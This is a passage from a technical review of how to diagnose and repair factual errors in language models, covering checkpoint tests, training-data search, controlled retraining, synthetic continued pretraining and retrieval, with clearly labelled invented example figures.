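Simhi and colleagues then tested whether errors made despite knowledge respond differently to interventions than errors attributed to ignorance. An added instruction to answer factually despite any problems in the text corrected 9 to 51% of the first group, but only 1 to 3% of the second. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) followed up in *HACK* with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states to push them towards the pattern typical of correct answers. Steering corrected 13 to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5 to 7% of the others. Because steering adds no new facts,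 they take this difference as confirmation that their method separates the two kinds of error.

It confirms that the groups differ in how accessible the answer is, but it is less certain that they differ in whether the model stores it. When the model answers a question correctly six times out of six, the right answer is near the top of its probabilities, so a small push can bring it back. The same push would not bring back a stored answer with a probability of one in a thousand. Six misses are also compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, so the "ignorance" group must contain some recall failures. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few repairs in that group to questions that were sorted wrongly.

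They also trained a classifier on the hidden states to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge, and errors from ignorance. It was right about 50% of the time with the mild prompts and 60 to 70% with the false examples, compared with 33% by chance. The hidden states contain some information about the type of error, but far too little to diagnose an individual wrong answer.

Confidence alone doesn't identify the cause of an error either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds cases where a model has stored the right answer but, after a slight change to the prompt, gives a wrong one with high certainty. A confident error therefore doesn't have to come from a false document. A diagnosis for one model also doesn't apply to another. In *HACK*, among questions whose answers two models had both stored, the models rarely failed on the same ones.

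### Search the training data

If the training data are open, the developer can search them for the year directly. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that finds word sequences of any length in a trillion tokens of text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on it to trace the answers of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. Within about five seconds, the tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, keeps the rarest, and shows the documents they come from.

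For OLMo 2 32B, the search covers 4.6 trillion tokens, of which only 1.6 billion (0.03%) come from SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Someone who suspects that one of these later stages caused an error therefore needs to read only a tiny part of the data closely.

Three searches make sense for the bridge. Searching for its name together with 1931 shows whether the fact was available. Searching for its name together with 1913 may turn up a source for the error, such as a web page with the last two digits swapped. Searching the SFT answers and preference pairs for the name alone shows whether later training mentioned the bridge.

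Each hit has to be read, since a page can contain the bridge's name and 1931 because the engineer's son was born that year. An empty result is also ambiguous, since a document may say that the bridge opened "two years after the crash", use an older name for it, or give the year in a table. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested exact matching on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace could still match snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below that of a rival method. Short search strings and several variants of the name are therefore safer than a whole sentence.

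Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents they retrieve as causes of an answer, or as evidence for it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) show why this warning matters in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, then searched all of that text for passages that led to its answers to 5,415 factual prompts. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the prompt and answer. TrackStar, their own gradient-based method, favours passages whose training update would point in nearly the same direction as an update towards the answer.

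BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 85% of the facts, compared with 52% for TrackStar. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the answer rose by an average of 0.8 points for BM25's passages and 2.1 points for TrackStar's. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose.

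Many influential passages only made an answer seem more likely in general. The model correctly placed the death of a man called Alemayehu Shumye in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. A wrong answer can arise in the same way. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers, and for 28.5% of them they found a passage that supported the answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the reference answer was "comedian". For the other errors, the passages often matched only part of the names, which suggests that the model guessed from partial information. If the model gives the year as 1913, there may be no document with that error, and the year may instead come from passages about other bridges.

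Most developers can't use TrackStar, because the index for this one model took up 87 terabytes. Its influence test also measures how one more training step on a passage would change the finished model, so it can't show what effect the passage had when the model was first trained on it.

### Change one thing and train again

The checkpoints before and after preference tuning differ in the examples they have trained on, the loss, the learning rate and the number of updates. Comparing their answers shows when the error appeared, but any of these differences could have caused it. Even a training document that contains the wrong answer may have had no effect. To say that something caused the error, one has to know what the model would have answered without it, which requires a second training run that differs only in that respect.

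To test whether the loss caused the error, the developer goes back to the SFT checkpoint and repeats preference tuning on the same pairs with a different objective. For example, they might compare ordinary DPO with SFT on the chosen answers alone. If 1913 appears only after DPO, the loss matters. If it appears after both, the chosen answers are the more likely source, and a further run can remove or relabel the relevant pairs. Reinforcement learning complicates this test because the model writes its own training answers, and changing the loss soon changes those answers. Holding the data fixed then means keeping the questions, the grader and the number of samples the same, as Zhang and colleagues did when they compared six objectives.

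To test for missing data, the developer adds documents that state the year, then repeats SFT and preference tuning, without changing any loss or setting. The comparison run should get the same amount of extra text about something else, since additional training can change a model whatever its content. An improvement over the comparison run shows that the documents help, but not that the fact was absent, because more training on a fact can also strengthen one that the model had stored weakly. To show that the fact was absent, the developer still needs the passage test from before the training.

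Changing both things in all four combinations shows whether they depend on each other. These are invented results for a few hundred bridges:

| Percentage of years right (invented) | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 20 | 24 |
| Added documents | 45 | 70 |

The new loss adds 4 points without the documents and 25 points with them. The difference,

$$(70 - 45) - (24 - 20) = 21,$$

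is the interaction. A developer who had tested the new loss only on the old data would have dismissed it, and one who had only added documents would have missed half of the possible gain.

A poor choice of test facts can spoil an otherwise careful experiment. It is best to split one large pool of similar facts at random into three groups. The first appears in both the added documents and the practice questions, the second only in the documents, and the third in neither. The second group shows whether the model can use a new fact without having practised the question. The third reveals side effects on old facts, such as interference or a general improvement in recall. Reworded duplicates have to be removed, for the reasons discussed under reinforcement learning.

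If the experiment covers only questions the model gets wrong, the developer should select them with one set of samples and measure the starting rate with another, because the model will get some of them right on a later attempt even without training. The test also has to be large enough. With 400 facts, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about plus or minus 5 points, and a second run with a different random seed may also shift the score.

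### Catching the alignment step in the act

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, followed single false facts through reinforcement learning. A correctness reward depends only on the final answer, so a response can earn it even if its reasoning contains false statements. In their illustration, a model asked about the highest mountain writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and answers correctly. GRPO then makes every token of that response more probable, including the ones about Arizona.

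They trained six open models with GRPO on two sets of questions, one about long stories and articles and one from TriviaQA. From responses with correct final answers, they extracted false claims and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false claim and three other wrong options. They then tested nine checkpoints from across the training run. If the model wrote the false claim h just after checkpoint p, and T is the last checkpoint, the score is

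$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_p, h)$$

where $a(M_j, h)$ is 1 if checkpoint j picks the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. A positive average means that the models chose the claims more often after training on them.

The average rise was 4.83 points. As a control, Atmakuru and Goyal extracted false claims in the same way from the models' answers to questions outside the training set. The models later chose those claims only 0.17 points more often. Without the control, one could have attributed the rise to a general effect of training, such as the models becoming more confident in their existing answers.

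The models learned false claims just as strongly when they had later retracted them. A small KL penalty reduced the rise on the story questions by only about half a point, and a second pass through the training data didn't undo the rise. When "None of the above" replaced one of the other wrong options, the models chose that option 7.2 points less often after training on the claim. The rise was largest for questions that a model seldom got right, probably because GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage. *Beyond Reasoning* also found that training on such questions improved recall the most, and its short answers left no room for intermediate false statements.

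Training on the questions therefore caused the rise. The control doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding each claim, because the held-out questions had no training of any kind. Comparing claims from rewarded and unrewarded answers to the same question would be a stricter test. The effect on ordinary answers may also be smaller, because a model that picks a false claim from a list won't necessarily write it unprompted. However, the model did become more likely to write the claims after training on them, which supports the result.

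### Reading the results

The tests together point to five common causes.

| Likeliest cause | Plain question, stage by stage | Passage and multiple choice | What repairs it with all else unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Wrong from the base model on | No better than guessing | Documents that state the fact |
| Recall failure | Mostly wrong from the base model on | Mostly right | Practice in recalling other facts |
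| Damage by SFT | Right in the base model, wrong after SFT | Often still right | Different SFT examples, or a limit on drift |
| Damage by preference tuning | Right until SFT, wrong afterwards | Often still right | Different labels, pairs or loss |
| Abstention | "I don't know" after tuning | Right if the model holds the fact | A different reward for abstaining |

The three versions of the bridge error from the beginning might produce the following invented numbers. In the third version, preference tuning caused the error. Each figure except the document count is the number of correct answers in 128 attempts.

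| Test (invented results) | Never stored | Stored, not recalled | Lost in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain question | 1 | 8 | 103 |
| SFT model, plain question | 0 | 5 | 97 |
| Preference-tuned model, plain question | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Preference-tuned model, passage | 2 | 105 | 92 |
| Preference-tuned model, four options | 34 | 98 | 89 |
| Documents found that state 1931 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
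| New run with documents added | 81 | 64 | 20 |
| New run with recall practice on other bridges | 2 | 57 | 31 |
| New run with corrected preference labels | 1 | 7 | 96 |

Only documents help with the facts in the "never stored" column. The one or two right answers there are what guessing among 100 years would produce. The 34 right answers on the four-option questions are 27% of the total, or 2% after correcting for chance.

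The plain question gives almost the same results whether the year is missing from the model or stored but not recalled. The passage test distinguishes the two cases, with 105 right answers when the year is stored and 2 when it is missing. Adding documents helps in both cases, so a developer who tried only that would have concluded that the year was missing. Practice on other bridges is better evidence that the year is stored, because it raises the score to 57 without supplying the year.

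In the last column, the score drops sharply between SFT and preference tuning, but the model still produces the year when given the passage. Preference tuning is the likely cause, and the new run with corrected labels confirms it. If a search of the preference pairs had found three chosen answers with the year 1913, that would have been a good reason to try this run first, but the run would still have been needed. If the base model had scored 103 and the SFT model 14, SFT would have been the likely cause by the same reasoning.

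If the tuned model instead replies "I don't know" 120 times out of 128, the meaning of those refusals depends on the SFT model's score. If the SFT model answered correctly 97 times, tuning has made the model too cautious. If it was right once or never, the tuned model has learned to refuse a question it couldn't reliably answer, and the underlying cause is whatever kept the SFT model from producing the year.

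### What can still mislead

The grader may treat the checkpoints differently. If it accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is

$$p = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a base model and its SFT version both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer. If the grader marks as correct 70% of the base model's rambling right answers and 95% of the SFT model's tidy ones, the scores will be 42% and 57%, and SFT will seem to have taught the model something. Checking a sample from each stage by hand shows how often the grader accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Simhi and colleagues read 40 answers that exact matching had marked wrong and found only one that was essentially right, but their models had worked examples to copy the format from.

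The reference answer may itself be wrong or out of date. For example, a bridge may have opened in 1913 and its replacement on the same site in 1931. If the model answers 1913, it is correct about the older bridge, and the question is at fault for not specifying which bridge it means. Searching for the supposedly wrong year is a good way to discover this.

An error can also have several causes. Suppose the base model gives the right answer, 1931, 60% of the time, the SFT model 45% and the preference-tuned model 20%, and all other answers are 1913. The most frequent answer switches from right to wrong during SFT, so a test that compares only the most frequent answers attributes the error to SFT. But in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the natural scale for these training objectives, the right answer falls by 0.6 during SFT and by 1.2 during preference tuning. Two thirds of the decline therefore happens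 during preference tuning, after the most frequent answer has already switched.

Sometimes an error depends on both a gap in the data and a flaw in the alignment step. If the year is missing from the data and a correctness reward has taught the model never to abstain, either adding the year or changing the reward to make abstaining worthwhile would prevent the error, so it isn't useful to ask which is the real cause. The developer has to decide which is easier to change and whether users need the year or only need to avoid a false one.

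### When the weights and the data are closed

An outsider can still draw many answers from a closed commercial model and run the passage, rephrasing and multiple-choice tests, since these need only the model's output. Calderon and colleagues designed their method for such models. It can indicate that a recall failure is likely, or that none of the prompts tried elicits the fact. The passage test works only if the provider lets users turn thinking off.

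Probes and steering need access to the hidden states, so people outside the company cannot use them on a closed model. Without the base and SFT checkpoints, they also cannot tell at which stage the model lost a right answer. Comparing two released versions is a poor substitute because they can differ in several training stages at once.

When a closed model's training data can't be searched, open collections of web text are a partial substitute. If the bridge's opening year appears in many of their documents, it was probably also in the training data of a closed model trained on the web. If it appears in none, the fact is more likely to be missing from that data, though the company may have licensed a book that gives the year. If the bridge opened after the model's training data ended, the fact is almost certainly missing.

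Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. A customer can train the model on the fact it got wrong, or train it to recall other facts, and compare the results. This can identify a repair that works, but it doesn't show what caused the error, because the original SFT and preference tuning are unchanged. To test the cause, a researcher would have to reproduce the suspected training step on an open model such as Olmo 3 and see whether the same kind of error appears. Even if it did, the error in the closed model could still have a different cause.

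## When data is missing, what repairs the gap better than preference tuning?

Suppose testing shows that the model never stored the bridge's opening year, or that an SFT example taught it the wrong one. Instead of more preference tuning, the developer can correct the examples, train the model on documents that state the year, or have the system look it up when someone asks.

| Repair | What it changes | Main cost | Where it fails |
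|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the SFT examples | The example answers, and then a model retrained on them | Comparisons and several training runs | Neither the old answer nor the proposed one is right |
| Continued pretraining on synthetic documents | The model's parameters | Writing and training on hundreds of times the original text, with some loss of other abilities | The source text doesn't state or imply the fact |
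| Retrieval | The prompt | A search and a longer prompt for every question | The search misses the passage, or the model doesn't use it |

Knowledge editing is another option, but *RING* (2026), a paper on storing large text collections inside a model, notes that it works only for isolated facts.

### Correcting the examples instead of the model

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied what happens when both the example answers and the comparisons contain mistakes. In most of their experiments, small language models stood in for fallible people. For example, they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to half of the GSM8K maths problems and had it write solutions to the other half. They trained a second version to pick the better of two answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter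 model on the flawed solutions. They repeated this with larger models on GSM8K, with database queries, and with a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests.

The larger models did better than the small models that taught them, but much worse than models trained on correct examples. DPO helped when the judge was perfect, but with unreliable comparisons it added little or nothing and sometimes did harm. β is hard to set when the judge is unreliable, because a small β lets the model learn the judge's mistakes, while a large β keeps it close to the SFT model and therefore to the errors that DPO is supposed to remove.

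Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons to correct the SFT data:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't train on, since it would tend to repeat the mistakes in its own half.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing example answer.
4. Replace the old answer where the judge prefers the new one, starting with the most confident choices and changing at most 15% of the examples.
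5. Fine-tune the base model afresh on the corrected set, then repeat the process.

Because every round starts from the base model, the parameters carry over no errors from the round before. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
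| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO, comparing new answers with the examples | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| cDPO, a version designed for noisy comparisons | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |

Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. DPO in the third row used the same kind of comparison, but performance still declined, so label refinement's advantage seems to come from correcting the data and retraining. The comparisons also matter, because the models got worse on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced examples with new answers without using the judge.

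Ye and colleagues then ran a study with human workers and Llama 3 70B. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. They weren't allowed to look anything up. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons for each method in each of two rounds. For more than 20% of the prompts, workers preferred the model's answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence.

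GPT-4o judged the resulting models on AlpacaEval. Label refinement improved the model quickly in both rounds. DPO with a small β improved the model at first but then stalled, and DPO with a large β improved it slowly. DPO didn't fail as badly as in the simulations, probably because people can compare ordinary answers fairly reliably even in a hurry. The workers' answers were also short, so GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers could explain some of the improvement.

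### From maths problems to facts

Only one published example from the human study is plainly about a fact. A worker asked to explain "random forest" described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker chose the model's proposal, which correctly described a machine-learning method.

A little accounting shows when this kind of correction can work. Let a be the share of compared examples where only the new answer is right, b the share where only the old one is right, and q the judge's chance of choosing correctly in these cases. If every preferred answer goes into the data, the share of correct examples changes by

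$$aq - b(1-q)$$

The value of a can be large for solving mathematics problems, writing working queries and refusing unsafe requests, because a model can work out the right response to a case it hasn't trained on. With a = 20%, b = 10% and q = 60%, one round raises the share of correct examples by 8 percentage points.

For a missing fact, a is close to zero. The model trained on the other half of the examples can only guess the year the bridge opened, so the judge has no right answer to choose. The method is more promising if the base model stored 1931 and a careless worker wrote 1913 in an example. A model that never trained on that example may still answer 1931, and a judge who knows the year can put it into the data.

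Ye and colleagues compared their method only with DPO and its variants, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Their experiments are good evidence that bad examples need to be corrected in the training data. But Ye and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy separately, so the evidence about obscure facts is weak. The experiments on SFT with unknown facts showed that even a correct example can do harm if the model lacks the fact.

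### Many documents from one

As the invented biographies showed, a model needs training on several wordings of a fact before it can use it reliably. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduces EntiGraph, a method that generates these wordings automatically. A language model first lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and describes how they are related in the text. For a county history, the items might be the bridge and the flood that destroyed the previous bridge. The description would probably include the 1931 date in a new sentence, alongside other facts.

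Yang, Band and colleagues applied EntiGraph to the 265 stories and articles in QuALITY. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand 1.3 million tokens of source text about 350-fold, to 455 million. They then trained the base model Llama 3 8B on the result, mixed with general text to limit forgetting. The model's accuracy on four-option questions, answered without access to the sources, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, or from about 19% to 42% after correcting for guessing.

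Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse, and simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph's documents. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the original texts, so the gain from EntiGraph's documents can't all come from what GPT-4 already knew.

The writing model can also invent relations. Yang, Band and colleagues checked some of the synthetic text for a few books and found no factual errors, but they expect errors to be more likely with difficult material such as research papers. An invented year would be especially harmful because it would appear in many different contexts in the training text.

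### Why accuracy grows with the logarithm of tokens

Up to 455 million tokens, each doubling of the text raised accuracy by about the same number of points.

Yang, Band and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the source states direct links between some items. At each step, the method picks two items at random. If a chain of links leads from the first to the second, it writes down a link from the first item to every item along the chain. The trained model memorises whatever links appear. After t steps, its accuracy is roughly

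$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here p is the share of links that the source states directly, and C depends on how many pairs of items are connected by some chain. Each step writes down a given new link with probability $a_k$, and μ(k) is the share of links with that probability.

A link with probability a of appearing at each step takes about 1/a steps to appear. Suppose these probabilities range from one in a thousand to one in a million, spread evenly over the powers of ten. Every tenfold increase in text then adds about a third of the links, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. After a few million steps, nearly all the links have appeared and the curve flattens. Other curves with slowing growth would also satisfy the proof in the middle phase, but the logarithmic formula fits the measured accuracy well.

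EntiGraph is limited to facts that follow from the source. It rearranges them into forms that are easier to learn, but it can't supply an opening year that the source neither states nor implies.

In later tests, the gains from EntiGraph did level off. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 700 million tokens from EntiGraph and three other methods. With all four, accuracy plateaued below that of retrieval. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) tested questions that connect several documents and found that EntiGraph stopped helping once its output exceeded 1.5 times the length of the original text. EntiGraph relates items only within one document, so its output rarely contains the connections these questions need.

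Han and colleagues kept accuracy rising up to 700 million tokens by training on equal amounts of synthetic documents and synthetic questions with explained answers. They also told the model that wrote the documents to focus each one on a particular question. Including the title or company name with each text helped too, because the model otherwise had trouble linking facts to their source.

### What storing costs compared with recall

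Han and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive run took 1.3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, about three quarters of them for writing the documents with a 70-billion-parameter model. One H100, a widely used AI chip, would need 18.5 hours at its peak speed to perform them all. A real run would take several times as long because chips don't sustain that speed.

Damage to other abilities may matter more than the computing cost. When Yamamoto and Kawahara stored the QuALITY texts in a chat model, its average score on six general tests fell from 65.8% to 59.5%. Their style-debiased DPO then lowered it only to 58.7%. On GSM8K, the score fell from 75.6% to 53.1% during storage and to 51.1% after DPO. The comparison favours the preference stage because half of its data was general material included to prevent forgetting, compared with a tenth during storage. Self-distillation limited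 similar damage in SFT, so it might also help here.

Yamamoto and Kawahara also placed their model's scores on the EntiGraph curve and estimated that continued pretraining alone would have needed about 409 million more tokens to match the accuracy gain from their preference stage. That is roughly forty times the 10.9 million tokens of preference data they had used by then.

The estimate rests on one measured point, their model after 449 million tokens of storage. Its score fell close to the EntiGraph curve, but they had used a different starting model and test procedure. The estimate also extends the curve to about 860 million tokens, nearly twice the largest amount in the original experiment. If the curve flattens, as Han and colleagues found, more EntiGraph text might never produce the same gain. Better synthetic text might produce it with far fewer tokens.

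The factor of forty also depends on taking the best checkpoint of one run. The final gain averaged only 0.6 points over three complete runs. On the same curve, that corresponds to about 65 million tokens of extra storage, or three times the preference data in a complete run. Both comparisons apply only after the model has stored the facts, so the preference data can't replace the first 449 million tokens.

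### Looking the fact up

Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The system splits a collection of documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and adds those passages to the prompt. To correct a wrong year, the developer only has to change a document.

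In an early comparison, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 questions about events that happened after their models' training data ended. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, did something similar with events from 2024 and questions that combine several facts. Both used multiple-choice questions with four options. These are the percentages of correct answers:

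| Study and model | Before | Continued pretraining on the documents | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 87.5 |
| Same study, with ten paraphrases of each passage | 48.1 | 58.8 | – |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 58.5 |
| Same study, with ten paraphrases of each passage | 35.3 | 39.2 | – |
| Yang, Song and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 |
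| Yang, Song and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 |

Retrieval had an advantage because the researchers wrote the questions from the same documents that the system searched. Continued pretraining also used little varied text. In the 2026 study, it updated only a small set of parameters added to the attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention layers can prevent a model from learning new facts.

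SFT on questions did best in the 2026 study, with 81% for Mistral and 83% for Llama 2. This comparison isn't fair either, because the SFT models had trained on other questions about the same events and chose among the options with a purpose-built classifier. They may have learned the events, or partly learned what a correct option tends to look like.

With hundreds of times more synthetic text, training can catch up with retrieval. Han and colleagues compared the two on QuALITY, on medical records (LongHealth) and on company reports (FinanceBench):

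| Test and model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY, Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth, Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench, Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training did better in five of the six comparisons, but mostly by small margins, and FinanceBench has only 150 questions. Combining training with retrieval did best every time. In Ovadia and colleagues' test on new events, by contrast, fine-tuned models with retrieval did worse than the original models with retrieval. Training on a small amount of repetitive text had probably made the models worse at using the retrieved passages.

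### When retrieval fails

Retrieval can't help if no document in the collection states the fact. It can also fail when one does:

- **The search misses part of the evidence.** If it finds each necessary passage 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three passages for a three-part question only 73% of the time.
- **The model doesn't get the answer from the passages.** In Yang, Band and colleagues' test, the top eight passages included one from the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but the base model answered only 60.4% correctly. GPT-4 reached 86.1% with the whole article. Some passages probably came from the wrong part of the article, and the smaller model may have misread others.
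- **The model sticks to what it learned.** *FineTuneBench* (2024) warns that models don't reliably follow retrieved text, especially if it conflicts with their training. A model that learned 1913 may repeat it even with 1931 in the prompt.
- **The system never searches.** If the model decides when to look something up, it has to recognise that it needs to. Hou and colleagues point out that partial knowledge can make it confident enough to answer wrongly without searching.

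Retrieval results also depend on how many passages the model receives. In Ovadia and colleagues' anatomy test, Mistral scored 61.5% with one retrieved passage, 68.1% with two and 63.0% with three, and they found no rule for choosing the best number. Each search adds delay, and someone has to maintain the search system.

### Store first, then improve recall?

Yamamoto and Kawahara separate storage from recall with a simple product:

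$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Pr(\text{stored}) \times \Pr(\text{recalled} \mid \text{stored})$$

If a model has stored half of the facts and recalls 60% of those, it answers 30% of the questions correctly. Perfect recall would raise this to 50%, so any further gain would require storing more facts.

Experiments support storing the facts before preference tuning. On AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, nearly all the improvement came from continued pretraining. In PASTA, leaving out the documents reduced the benefit of DPO. The order also makes sense because the model writes its own rejected answers, and until it has stored the facts, those answers are little help in identifying which facts it stores but fails to recall.

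They also argue on theoretical grounds that the second stage should preserve most of what the first one stored, because the KL penalty limits drift. The guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. If the reward rises by 1 and β is 0.1, the KL divergence can be as large as 10. The inequality they use then limits the change in the answer probabilities to 2.2, but that change can't exceed 1 anyway. Qwen3 did lose some stored facts on AToKE.

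A model can practice answering questions while it is still learning the facts. Han and colleagues found that training on QuALITY documents mixed with questions about medical records worked better than training on the documents alone, even though the medical questions contained none of the documents' facts. Questions about the documents worked better still, probably because they taught both facts and recall. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that mixing questions into pretraining made it easier for models to use the biographies they had stored.

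It may be better to store new facts before a model becomes a chat assistant. Yang, Band and colleagues stored the QuALITY texts in a model and then ran SFT on general instructions, after which the model could summarise and compare articles that weren't in the prompt. Yamamoto and Kawahara stored the texts in a finished chat model, which then tended to skip its reasoning and give only the chosen option. But neither study tried both orders, and the two differ in too many ways to show which order is better.

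If the examples contain errors, Ye and colleagues suggest correcting the errors over several rounds before applying DPO or reinforcement learning. They haven't tested this combination, but preference tuning would then start from a model that has learned fewer mistakes, and could make larger gains without moving as far from that model.
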